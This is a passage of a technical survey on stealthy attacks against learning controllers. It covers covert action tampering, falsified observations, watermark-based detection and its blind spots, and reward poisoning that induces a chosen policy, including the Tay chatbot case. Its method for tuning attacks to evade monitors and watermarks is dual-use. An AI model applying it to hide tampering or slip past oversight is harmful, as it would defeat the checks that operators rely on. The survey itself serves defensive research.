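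The published version of the measure is an upper bound on the information rate, which Russo and Proutiere minimise to make the problem tractable. The bound counts the full evidence from each altered action, as though the monitor knew which actions were altered. For the attack in the first row of the table, the bound is 0.040 but the actual rate is 0.006, so a defender who relied on the bound would expect an alarm after about 230 hours instead of 1,470. The true least detectable attack can therefore stay hidden for longer than the calculation suggests.

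### Two experiments

In the warehouse experiment, each item costs 2 to buy, sells for 4 and costs 2 a day to store, and every order carries a fixed charge of 3. Daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. Russo and Proutiere let the system settle before each attack began and averaged the results over 100 simulations. They compared a size-limited attack, which could change an order by up to 3 items, with a randomised attack whose information rate was limited, and tuned the two to cause similar damage.

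The randomised attack took roughly three times as long to detect. The two monitors were a CUSUM test, which was given the attacked probabilities, and a generalized likelihood ratio test, which estimated them from recent data. A deterministic attack with a penalty for detectability behaved much as it would with the machine. Its long-run information rate took only two values, 0.56 and zero, as the penalty varied.

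The factor of three comes from one warehouse with one set of prices. The comparison also favours the randomised attack, because the size-limited attack was optimised for damage within its limit, without regard to detection. It therefore shows that a size limit alone is a poor way to hide an attack, which was the claim under test, but not how hard to detect the best size-limited attack could have been. The randomised attack was also not especially hard to detect in absolute terms. Its limit was 0.21 nats per step, and at that rate an owner who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 days would detect it in about 44 days.

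The second experiment used a linear system with a two-dimensional state, in which the controller tries to keep the state near zero and damage is the average squared distance from zero. Without an attack, deviations fade almost at once. Russo and Proutiere started the attacks after 25 steps and varied the weight that the adversary gave to damage relative to stealth. As the weight increased, the damage and the information rate both rose, and deviations took longer to fade. Near a critical weight, the system approached instability, where deviations no longer fade. Beyond that weight, no stealthy optimum exists, because instability makes the attack detectable.

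They also proved that in such systems the best attack drawn from a Gaussian distribution balances damage and stealth better than the best deterministic attack. They did not solve the much harder problem of finding the best attack overall.

### Where the assumptions matter

The theory assumes that the monitor knows the normal transition probabilities exactly, and the CUSUM test also requires knowledge of the attack. The second requirement is easier to drop. Santi and colleagues describe a fixed-threshold test that requires no knowledge of the adversary's policy, and its probability of missing an attack still shrinks at the fastest possible exponential rate as the record grows.

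If the adversary also has to learn the dynamics, the outcome depends on how quickly each side learns. In *Learning based attacks in Cyber Physical Systems* (2021), the adversary watches a linear system to learn its dynamics, then overrides the control signal and sends the controller false sensor readings. The controller shapes its own signals to make the attack easier to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a defender that learns without a model of the environment. The experience its detector needs grows in proportion to the adversary's experience, and also with the discount factor γ, as (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. For the same adversary experience, an agent with γ = 0.99 needs about 1,100 times as much as one with γ = 0.9, so a far-sighted agent may have trouble learning fast enough to detect the attack.

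Russo and Proutiere also assume that the process is ergodic, which here means that under every policy it keeps returning to the same states and visits each with a stable long-run frequency. This holds for the warehouse and the machine, but not for a drone that can crash. The drone's owner cares more about whether the alarm sounds before a crash than about the long-run evidence per step.

The delay formula applies to long records and rare false alarms. Patil and colleagues warn that KL divergence may not be the right measure of stealth over short periods, though it still gives some guarantees there. An inequality they use shows that no test's detection probability can exceed its false-alarm probability by more than √(K/2), where K is the total evidence in nats. An attack at 0.001 nats per step produces only 0.02 nats in 20 steps, so the margin is at most 10 percentage points. After 10,000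 steps the total is 10 nats and the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees any stealth. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) objects to defining stealth by a rate because any constant positive rate eventually leads to detection. Its own definition requires the margin to stay below a fixed limit for all time, so an adversary who gives away the same amount of evidence at every step cannot meet it for long.

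The formula is also inaccurate for very quiet attacks. With T = 10,000 and I = 0.0001, ln(T)/I is about 92,000 steps, by which time a CUSUM test would have raised about nine false alarms even without an attack. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* analyses this range. Standard approximations, which the paper proves exact in the limit for attacks matched to T, give a delay of about 4,600 steps. This is much shorter than the formula predicts, but the delay grows in proportion to T instead of ln(T), so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms delays detection proportionally.

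## Tampering that leaves no statistical trace, and active checks against it

An adversary who speeds up one careful hour in ten gives the monitor a little evidence every hour, so the monitor can eventually detect the attack. Other tampering leaves no evidence, however long the monitor watches. Santi and colleagues worked out when such tampering is possible against a monitor that sees only the sequence of states.

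### Deviations that the states cannot reveal

In this model, the controller wants to follow one fixed policy, but the adversary controls the actuator and follows another. Each policy gives the process a transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from any state to any other, averaged over the policy's choice of action. If the two policies have the same matrix, no test on the states does better than guessing, however long the record. If the matrices differ in even one entry, a monitor with unlimited time is certain to detect the deviation, because the observed transition frequencies converge to the true probabilities. The proof assumes that the process keeps returning to every state and that the monitor knows the matrix for the controller's policy.

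Whether an adversary has any room to deviate depends on the actions available in each state. Write the next-state probabilities of each action as a column, put the columns side by side and add a row of ones at the bottom to form a matrix C. If Δ lists the adversary's changes to the probability of each action, the states stay statistically normal when

C × Δ = 0

The upper rows of this equation require the next state to have the same distribution as before, and the row of ones requires the changes to sum to zero. If the rank of C (the number of linearly independent columns) equals the number of actions, the only solution is Δ = 0, so the adversary cannot change the policy undetected. If the rank is lower, the number of actions minus the rank gives the number of independent directions in which the adversary can shift the policy undetected.

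In one of the paper's examples, two actions lead to two possible next states with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The rank is 2, so no covert change exists. Another example has three actions with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), and rewards of 5, 3 and 4. The first and third actions have identical effects on the state, so the rank is still 2 and covert changes are possible along one direction. If the controller always prescribes the first action, the adversary can execute the third every time. This lowers the controller's reward by 1 on every visit to the state and can't be detected from the state record. To find the most damaging covert attack, the adversary only has to minimise the immediate reward in each state separately, because the future course of the process is unchanged. Each minimisation is a small linear program.

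Even when no two actions have identical effects, a mixture of actions can have the same effect as another action or mixture. The rank of C cannot exceed the number of possible next states, so in a state with more actions than next states, it is always possible to change the mix of actions without changing the next-state probabilities. Suppose the machine that wears out has a third setting, standard, which earns 9 an hour and leaves the machine worn with probability 0.3. "Always standard" earns 5.6 an hour on average, compared with 5 for "always careful". An adversary who ignores the command and tosses a coin between careful and fast running also wears the machine out with probability 0.3 per good hour, but those hours earn only 7 on average, and the long-run average falls to 4.4.

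An adversary can't always use an open direction, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. No mixture of the other settings wears the machine as little as careful running, so if the operator always prescribes careful running, every substitution shows up eventually. "Always careful" therefore guarantees 5 an hour against any perfectly covert adversary, while "always standard" guarantees only 4.4. Santi and colleagues recommend comparing policies this way. The best policy in normal operation may allow more damaging covert tampering than a policy that earns slightly less.

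### How quickly other deviations show up

Real records are finite, so a deviation that does change the transition matrix may still escape. Santi and colleagues cap the probability of a false alarm and ask how fast the best test's probability of a miss falls as the record grows. For a record of n steps it falls roughly as e^(−nE), where E is the error exponent:

E = average of D(normal next state‖attacked next state)

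The average weights each state by how often it occurs in normal operation. If an adversary changes every "careful" to "fast", E is 0.31 nats per hour, and the probability of a miss falls tenfold about every 7.5 hours. If the adversary alters one careful hour in ten at random, E is about 0.006 nats per hour, and the same drop takes about 380 hours.

This divergence, D(normal‖attacked), reverses the order used in the information rate, which compares attacked with normal. A test with a capped false alarm rate misses an attack when the attacked process happens to produce a normal-looking record, and D(normal‖attacked) measures how unlikely that is. For subtle attacks, the two divergences are nearly equal.

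Their fixed-threshold test for unknown attacks raises an alarm whenever the observed transition frequencies diverge from the normal ones by at least η. The probability of a false alarm falls roughly as e^(−ηn). But if an attack's information rate is below η, the divergence settles below the threshold, and more data makes the test more likely to miss the attack. With η = 0.01, the adversary who alters one hour in ten would permanently escape detection. Lowering η as the record grows would fix this, but the probability of a false alarm would fall more slowly.

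### Adversaries who adjust to the alarm

Let T be the required average time between false alarms. An adversary with no perfectly covert option can still make the detection delay grow in proportion to T by weakening its attack as T increases. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* calls such an adversary covert and proves that this works if T × D(normal‖attacked) stays bounded as T grows, under conditions that hold for Gaussian and exponential data.

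Weakening the attack also limits the damage. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculated the limit for a signal that is pure random noise until an adversary gives it a steady drift μ. In continuous time the CUSUM test has exact formulas. With alarm threshold h,

average time to a false alarm = (2/μ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

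average detection delay = (2/μ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

They measure damage as the drift multiplied by the delay. For T = 10,000, the formulas give the following figures.

| Drift | Detection delay | Damage before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,630 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

A moderately patient adversary does the most damage here. An extremely patient one does little because its attack, though it lasts almost until the next false alarm, is too weak. As T grows, the most damaging drift shrinks roughly as 1/√T and the total damage grows as √T. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 therefore lets such an adversary do about ten times as much damage, though the loss per step still shrinks towards zero. By contrast, the adversary who swaps settings on the machine causes a loss of 1.25 an hour indefinitely, whatever T is.

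### What the monitor would have to record

The theorem about transition matrices applies to monitors that use only states. A controller usually knows more, including its own commands. Suppose the operator tosses a coin each hour to choose between careful and fast running, but the adversary always executes a faulty setting that spoils the product and wears the machine with probability 0.3. The state record looks normal because choosing by coin toss also gives an overall wear probability of 0.3. But the machine now wears out too often after "careful" and too rarely after "fast". A monitor that matches transitions with commands would detect this in about 125 hours if set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 hours.

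The table applies the same reasoning to the adversary who replaces "standard" with a coin toss between careful and fast running.

| Record | Effect on this attack | What can stay hidden in general |
|---|---|---|
| States | Invisible | Any change that keeps the transition matrix |
| States and prescribed actions | Invisible | Any change that keeps the normal response to each command |
| Prescribed actions and independently measured executed actions | Exposed in the first altered hour | No substitution |
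| States and independently measured rewards | Exposed in the first altered hour, or in roughly 115 hours if hourly earnings vary with a standard deviation of 4 | Only changes that leave the average measured reward intact |

The first row is Santi and colleagues' theorem. The second follows from Russo and Proutiere's information rate, which is zero in exactly these cases. The last two rows are inferences that neither paper tests. They also depend on measurements that the adversary cannot alter, so a log of executed actions is useless if the controller fills it in by copying its own commands.

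For an owner who worries more about damage than about tampering itself, rewards are the most useful additional data to monitor. An attack that leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged also leaves their average unchanged, so no attack can lower the average measured reward and remain perfectly covert. The measured reward must also reflect what the owner cares about. For example, a count of finished parts would miss an attack that makes the parts defective.

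*Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a related conclusion for a controller that learns without a model of its environment. Its detector tracks the running average of a quantity called the Bellman deviation. It can guarantee both reliable detection and few false alarms if and only if the defender has an "informational advantage" over the adversary.

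### False observations

So far, the adversary has altered actions while the monitor saw the true states. Franzmeyer and colleagues study the reverse, where the actions are carried out correctly but the adversary falsifies what the victim sees. They call an undetectable attack of this kind a perfect illusory attack.

They illustrate it with a one-step process that starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions, earning an expected reward of 1 without interference. An ordinary attack always reports the wrong state and cuts the reward to 0, but the victim then sees the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Each episode yields 0.23 nats of evidence on average, so a monitor that allows one false alarm per 10,000 episodes would detect the attack in about 40.

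The perfect illusory attack always reports the wrong state in the first state and does so half the time in the second. The victim then sees each state exactly as often as it should, so no test on its observations can detect the attack. The victim's expected reward is 1/6, which would result, for example, if the right action earned 2 in the first state and 0.5 in the second and the wrong action earned nothing. The adversary thus gives up a sixth of the possible damage for perfect stealth. The attack also depends on the victim not seeing its reward, which Franzmeyer and colleagues assume throughout.

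Franzmeyer and colleagues also define attacks that may leave up to ε nats of evidence over a whole episode. They measure this evidence as D(normal‖attacked), the same direction as Santi and colleagues' error exponent and the reverse of the information rate. A limit on D(normal‖attacked) permits observations that could never occur normally, provided they are rare, whereas any such observation makes the information rate infinite. At ε = 0, limits in the two directions are equivalent.

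Their experiments used four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The victims used a learned anomaly detector that fed a CUSUM test with a 3% false-alarm rate. It caught two established kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Without detection, the established attacks did more damage than the illusory ones. When the researchers counted each detected episode as harmless, the damage from the established attacks dropped to nearly zero, and the illusory attacks did the most.

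Making the victim's policy more robust was not a substitute for detection, because the two standard methods tested helped less against larger falsifications. When falsifications were limited to 0.05 per step, randomized smoothing improved the victim's performance by 61% on average, and training against an adversary improved it by 10%. At a limit of 0.2, the improvements were 15% and 8%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues set ε for each task according to how sensitive this detector was, so a better detector might catch the same attacks. But no detector working from the same observations could catch perfect illusory attacks.

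They also showed ten people videos of two of the tasks, first a clean one and then a random mix of clean and attacked ones. The participants recognised the established attacks with high accuracy but called illusory-attack videos suspicious about as often as clean ones, with no statistically significant difference at the 95% confidence level. With ten participants and short videos, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is weaker evidence that people cannot spot illusory attacks than that they can spot the established ones.

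### Adding secret randomness to the commands

In a replay attack, an adversary records sensor readings during normal operation and later feeds them to the controller while tampering with the equipment. Because the readings are genuine, a monitor that checks whether they look normal does not detect the attack. To detect it, the controller can add secret random variations, called a watermark, to its commands and test whether the readings respond to them. Replayed readings lack the response to the current variations because they were recorded under earlier ones.

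*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that, in linear systems with Gaussian noise, a dishonest sensor can pass the paper's two tests only if its "additive distortion power", roughly the long-run average power of the distortion it adds, is zero. The tests run over an infinite period, so this guarantee does not exclude short bursts of distortion that become ever rarer. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) uses a CUSUM test to detect false sensor readings quickly. It also notes that even if the adversary knows the watermark's statistical distribution, the controller can detect the false readings as long as they are independent of the watermark's actual random values.

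In *Dynamic Watermarking for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Tang, Song and Gupta (2025) extend the method to processes with a finite number of states and actions. They bound the mean time between false alarms and the mean detection delay, and calculate how sensitive the controller's performance is to the watermark. They demonstrate the method by detecting false readings in a sensor network.

The natural watermark in a finite process is an occasional different action, chosen at random, because you can't add a little noise to an action like "careful". The original machine, which has only careful and fast running, shows how the test works and what its downside is.

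1. In each good hour the operator prescribes careful running, except that a secret random draw sometimes changes it to fast.
2. The monitor receives the reported next state and looks up its probability given the action actually prescribed.
3. It compares this with the probability of the same report if the readings were a recording, unrelated to today's commands.
4. It adds up the evidence in a CUSUM test.

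The table gives approximate figures for an adversary who replays old readings recorded under the same policy, with one false alarm allowed per 10,000 hours.

| Share of good hours changed to fast | Average reward per hour | Detection delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | Never detected |
| 1% | 4.98 | 3,020 |
| 10% | 4.84 | 330 |
| 50% | 4.38 | 125 |

For small watermarks, the cost is proportional to the share of altered hours, and the detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to it. The main argument for varying the watermark's strength over time is that the operator incurs this cost every hour, even if no attack ever comes.

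### Two adaptive watermarks

In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to set the strength of the watermark on machine tool controllers. The agent receives the current measurement and the monitor's estimated probability of an attack. Its reward increases with the monitor's confidence and decreases with the size of the watermark and any disturbance to the machine's movement.

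Without a watermark, replay is invisible to the monitor, which compares each reading with a prediction based on the last reading and the current command. If the adversary replays a stretch recorded under similar conditions, the prediction errors have the same distribution as usual. With a watermark, the variance of the errors rises during replay by an amount that depends on both the old watermark, which is in the recording, and the new one, which is not.

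On an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, the adversary replayed readings from step 600 onwards and reversed the commands to the machine. Over 40 runs, DynaMark raised the alarm after one step on average, and its estimated probability of an attack reached at least 0.95 within 15 steps. A strong constant watermark detected the attack about as quickly but used more energy and disturbed normal operation more. In a physical test with a stepper motor, the estimated probability reached 1 within five samples of the start of the replay. These delays cannot be compared with those in the tables above, because the alarm threshold allowed a false alarm about every 200 steps.

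Training the agent with parts of its reward removed showed how much the balance between those parts matters. An agent rewarded only for the monitor's confidence detected attacks immediately, but used about 130 times as much watermark energy as DynaMark and disturbed the movement about 100 times as much. An agent penalised only for energy used less than a tenth of DynaMark's energy and took 34 steps on average to expose an attack.

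Aftabi and colleagues also proved that a watermark of limited strength keeps the average squared disturbance bounded if the controller already damps small deviations. The guarantee is local, and this bound rises with the watermark's maximum strength.

Camera images are harder to check, because nobody can write down how each pixel should change after a command. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict a compressed description of the next images from the current description and the watermarked commands. It tests the network in a simulation where a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. During the attack, the robot receives old images, so it may move towards a person it cannot see.

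With the watermark, the monitor detected the replay in 29 of 30 attacked episodes, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining episode, it raised an alarm before the attack began. Without the watermark, it detected no replays. The watermark also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 clean episodes, compared with none without it.

In a separate test, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 attacked episodes when the alarm was ignored. It never came that close when a persistent alarm triggered a controlled stop, and the minimum clearance rose from 2.3 to 12.2 centimetres. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack. For a robot working next to a person, an unnecessary stop is much better than a collision, but a false alarm in one out of five clean episodes would be hard to accept in a factory. Parameshwaran and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

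### Tampering that a watermark misses

A watermark randomly varies the commands to test whether the process responds normally, so it cannot reveal tampering that leaves the response the monitor sees unchanged. This follows from the theory, though none of these papers tests it. Suppose the operator who uses the standard setting secretly mixes in some careful and fast hours at random. An adversary who reads each command can carry out the careful and fast ones faithfully and replace only "standard" with a coin toss between the other two. The wear after every command stays normal, but the operator still loses 2 on average for each altered hour.

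Secrecy is the other weak point, especially on the control channel, which carries the watermark. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot observe the watermark. Aftabi and colleagues let the adversary intercept commands, but it only replays old readings and doesn't use the commands' contents. They argue that changing the watermark's strength makes its statistics harder to learn. The reasoning in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* implies, however, that the main danger is an adversary who knows the watermark's current random values, not just their statistics, and can predict how the process should respond to them.

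A perfect illusory attack meets this condition by definition, because the false observations respond to the victim's actual actions with the normal probabilities. Random variation in those actions would produce exactly the expected response, so a watermark would not expose the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences alone may not be enough and call for protecting the observation channels better, including in hardware.

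## Altered rewards: when a chosen policy can be induced

An adversary who controls the rewards can make fast running look better than careful running, which is impossible by only changing "careful" commands into "fast" ones. The adversary may not need to break into the system, because many systems get their rewards from users. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that recommender systems learn from clicks and purchases, and that a chatbot may learn from the mood of the replies it receives. Hostile users can therefore supply false rewards by using the product. The paper's real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that a group of Twitter users quickly taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks.

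### Why the cost can fall over time

Suppose the adversary wants the agent to run the machine fast whenever it is in the good state. With γ = 0.9, "always fast" has a value of 44 from that state. Running carefully for one hour and then returning to fast has an expected value of 44.88, which is 0.88 higher. If the adversary lowers the reward for each careful hour from 6 to 5, that value drops to 43.88, and "always fast" becomes the best policy in the poisoned problem. The attack does not rely on a flaw in the learning algorithm, so a better learner would find the wrong policy sooner.

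The adversary has to change a reward only when the agent runs carefully, which it does less and less often. Suppose the agent runs carefully for 100 of the first 10,000 hours and 1,000 of the first million. The total attack cost rises from 100 to 1,000, but the average per hour falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. If the adversary changes nothing when the learner takes a target action, the average change per step is at most the largest single change times the share of steps on which the learner departs from the target policy. For a no-regret learner, that share shrinks to zero. In their simulations, on a four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task, the average change kept falling against a no-regret learner. It levelled off against Q-learning,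 a standard algorithm that updates its estimates of Q after every step, because the Q-learner never stopped trying random actions.

The adversary cannot reduce the total change to the rewards by also altering those for the target actions. Raising the reward for fast running by 1.5 would make "always fast" the best policy too, but the adversary would have to add 1.5 in every fast hour for as long as the agent kept learning, so the total would grow in proportion to time.

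If the adversary leaves the target actions alone, however, it must make larger individual changes. On the machine, it has to lower the careful reward by just over 0.88. If it may alter everything, it can lower the careful reward by half that, just over 0.44, and raise all the others by the same amount. This has the same effect because adding the same amount to every reward does not affect which policy is best. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations, where the attack whose largest change was smaller had the higher running cost.

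### From teaching to poisoning

Researchers changed rewards to help agents before they studied reward changes as an attack. In reward shaping, a designer adds rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy. Rakhsha and colleagues note that poisoning is mathematically the same as machine teaching, in which a teacher chooses what a learner sees. They trace work on manipulated rewards back to a 2008 paper on policy teaching by Zhang and Parkes.

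*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a victim that learns from a stored set of records. The victim estimates rewards and transition probabilities by averaging, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The adversary can edit only the rewards, but by any amount. If every state-action pair appears in the records at least once, the adversary can induce any target policy.

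The size of the edits depends on how bad the target is. Let G be the largest gap, over all states, between the action value of the best alternative and that of the target action. Ma and colleagues proved that, apart from a small safety margin, the largest edit in the attack that changes the rewards least is between (1 − γ)G/2 and (1 + γ)G/2. For the machine, G is 1.375, so the range is 0.07 to 1.31, and the actual largest edit is 0.44. The total change to the rewards can grow in proportion to the number of records, because the data are already collected and non-target actions do not become rarer in them as the learner's preferences change.

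*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), the first version of the work by Rakhsha and colleagues, extended the analysis to agents that learn as they act. It also considered adversaries who alter transition probabilities instead of rewards, which is not always enough to induce the target policy.

### Limits on the change per step

Zhang and colleagues let the adversary change any one reward by at most Δ, and looked for values of Δ at which an attack on a Q-learner must fail or can succeed.

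If every reward is off by at most Δ, a discounted total is off by at most Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ with γ = 0.9. The learner's estimates provably end up within this distance of the true action values, whatever the adversary does. The adversary can therefore raise the learner's estimate for the target action by at most 10Δ and lower its estimate for the best action by at most 10Δ. If the true gap G between the two actions is more than 20Δ, the target action cannot overtake the best one. In general, the attack fails if Δ is below (1 − γ)G/2 and can succeed if Δ is above (1 + γ)G/2. The same two expressions bound the largest edit in the stored-data case.

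The running example is a chain of five states. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end adds 1, so the best policy always moves right. The adversary wants the agent to move left in the leftmost state, where a wall keeps it in place.

| Limit on the change per step | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | The learner eventually settles on the best policy, so the attack fails |
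| Above 0.132 | An attack with a fixed rule for changing rewards succeeds |
| Above 1 | An attack that responds to the learner's progress succeeds, and quickly |

The first two figures come from the formulas, with a gap of about 0.139, and the third comes from simulation. In other problems the first row may split in two, with a range of Δ where the adversary cannot enforce its target but can still keep the learner from settling on the best policy.

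The theorems give no guarantee either way between 0.0069 and 0.132. The ratio of the upper threshold to the lower one is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 when γ = 0.9 and would be 199 for a more far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99. The true boundary can be well inside the range between the thresholds. On the machine, the thresholds are 0.07 and 1.31, but changes of just over 0.44 are enough. On the chain, every attack that Zhang and colleagues tried at a limit of 0.1 worked. The theorems also assume a learning rate that shrinks over time, but the learner in the experiments used a fixed rate of 0.9.

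### Attacks that respond to the learner

If the adversary uses a fixed rule, which always changes the reward for a given state and action in the same way, it has to wait for the learner to explore. A Q-learner that explores by occasionally acting at random may reach a distant state only through a long run of random moves, each different from the action it currently estimates to be best. The number of steps it needs to try every action in every state can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states.

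An adaptive adversary sees the learner's current estimates and uses rewards to lead the learner to the target states. Zhang and colleagues proved that in grid-like environments such an attack needs only polynomially many steps, provided that Δ is large enough and the number of target states is at most roughly the logarithm of the total number of states. The limit on target states matters because each extra one multiplies a factor in their bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate, which is 20 with two actions and 10% exploration.

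In 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 steps on the five-state chain, a fixed rule with a limit of 0.2 left the learner off target for 9,430 steps on average, compared with 30.4 for the adaptive attack with a limit of 1. When the researchers varied the chain's length from 3 to 12 states, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially for the best fixed rule they found and linearly for the adaptive attacks. The argument relies heavily on these measurements because the theorems give only upper bounds for the two attacks and do not prove that every fixed rule is slow.

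The adaptive attack is fast because it makes large changes to the rewards. When changes were limited to 0.1, it did no better than a fixed rule, and a change of 1 is as large as the entire reward for reaching the goal. Its "cost" of 30.4 counts steps off target, not how much the adversary changed the rewards, so it cannot be compared with the attack costs above.

### Options that share features

The results so far treat each state-action pair as a separate table entry, so the adversary can make one action look worse without affecting the rest. Larger systems estimate rewards from features that many actions share, so a false reward for one action also shifts the learner's estimates for others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) showed in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that this can protect the learner.

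They studied linear bandits, which are decision problems without states. Each option has a list of features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has to discover the weights. In their example there are three options:

- A has features (0, 1)
- B has features (1, 2)
- C has features (−1, 2)

The true weights are (1, 1), so A earns 1, B earns 3 and C earns 1. The adversary wants the learner to choose A almost always. To keep the total change to the rewards small, it has to leave A's reward at 1, which fixes the second weight at 1. If the adversary makes the learner estimate the first weight as w, B appears to earn 2 + w and C appears to earn 2 − w. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and A cannot look best. Without C, the attack is easy because setting w = −2 makes B appear to earn 0, less than A.

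The shared features rule out only attacks that require a small total change to the rewards. An adversary could still succeed with all three options present. With weights of (0, −0.1), A appears to earn −0.1 and the other two −0.2, but the adversary then has to lower A's reward by 1.1 every time the learner chooses it, for ever.

Wang and colleagues call such a problem intrinsically robust because the protection comes from the features, the rewards and the choice of target, so an ordinary learning algorithm benefits from it. They proved that solving a simple optimisation problem distinguishes the attackable cases from the robust ones. If every option has its own weight, as in the classic bandit problem, an attacker can always succeed while changing the rewards only a little in total.

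### A test for linear MDPs

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended this result to problems with states and several steps. In their model, training consists of T episodes of H steps each. A feature map φ describes every state-action pair by d numbers, and the process is a linear MDP if, at each step h,

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) × P_h⁽¹⁾(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) × P_h⁽ᵈ⁾(s′)

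In the first line, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ_h. In the second, the next-state distribution is a mixture of d fixed distributions, with the features as the proportions. Action values are therefore also weighted sums of the features. The features can be complicated, for example the output of a neural network. An ordinary finite MDP is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

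The adversary knows the process and has a target policy π†. The linear MDP is attackable for this target if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. The learner has to follow π† only in states that π† visits.

To test for this, one looks for false reward weights θ†_h that maximize the margin ε under three constraints. Q† is the action value under the false weights when the agent follows π† afterwards.

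1. Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s, a) + ε for every other action a. In every state that π† visits, the target action must look better than each alternative by at least ε.
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h. The false weights must give the target actions their true rewards, so the adversary pays nothing while the learner obeys.
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d. The false weights must be no longer, as a vector, than the model allows for true ones, which keeps each change to a reward within bounds.

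The process is attackable for π† if and only if the largest margin, ε\*, is positive. Because π† is fixed, Q† depends linearly on the false weights, so the search is a convex problem. Standard software solves it efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

The third constraint is fairly loose because it allows false rewards below 0, although true rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1. A learner that rejected negative rewards would be safe from some targets that count as attackable under the test. Suppose the machine had an idle setting that earns nothing and causes as much wear as careful running. An adversary who must keep rewards at or above zero could make the other settings look as worthless as idling, but could not make idling look better.

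### What the margin implies

If ε\* is positive, a low-cost attack exists for the same reason as on the machine. In the poisoned problem, each episode in which the learner departs from π† adds at least ε\* to its regret, which is its total loss relative to the best policy. If its regret after 10,000 episodes is 200 and ε\* is 0.1, it has departed in at most 2,000 of them. The adversary incurs a bounded cost in each of those episodes and none in the others, so the total cost grows no faster than the regret. For a no-regret learner, the regret grows more slowly than T, and so does the cost.

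When the largest margin is negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues argue by contradiction that an attack cannot succeed by altering only a few rewards. Suppose such an attack worked against LSVI-UCB, a no-regret algorithm for linear MDPs. The learner would then follow π† in nearly every episode, and true rewards would far outnumber the altered ones, so its estimates for the target actions would approach the truth. Because it keeps choosing those actions, its estimates must rank them at least as high as the rest. The estimates would therefore meet the constraints of the test with a margin of zero or more, which contradicts the assumption that the largest margin is negative.

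If the margin is exactly zero, the argument excludes only attacks that use the kind of false weights in the test. Robustness also means only that some no-regret learner resists every attack that changes the rewards little overall, not that all such learners do. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe the resistant learner as a standard algorithm with no special defences, but their proof modifies it by increasing its regularisation (a term that holds its estimates back) as training goes on. Their regret bound for the modified version grows as T^(3/4), whereas the known bound for the original grows as √T.

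The result also applies to only one target policy at a time. An adversary may accept any of several similar policies, and may be able to induce one of them even if the exact target cannot be induced. An owner who wants assurance therefore has to test every policy that would do serious harm.

With one-step episodes, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' test reduces to the one for linear bandits. It also covers a two-step counterexample by Rangi and colleagues, where the margin is −0.1. For an ordinary finite MDP with a limit Δ on each change, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the margin as 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold. This formula is better read as a guaranteed margin than as the largest one. On the machine, it is negative for Δ = 0.9, yet lowering the careful reward by 0.9 makes "always fast" the best policy.

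### Does the test predict real attacks?

Few real tasks are linear MDPs in any obvious set of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used a method called CTRL (contrastive representation learning), which trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks. In each, the adversary's target was a visibly different behaviour:

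- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot that should run forwards, had to run backwards.
- MountainCar, a car that should climb the hill on its right, had to climb the one on its left.
- Pendulum, which the agent should balance upright, had to stay at 90 degrees.

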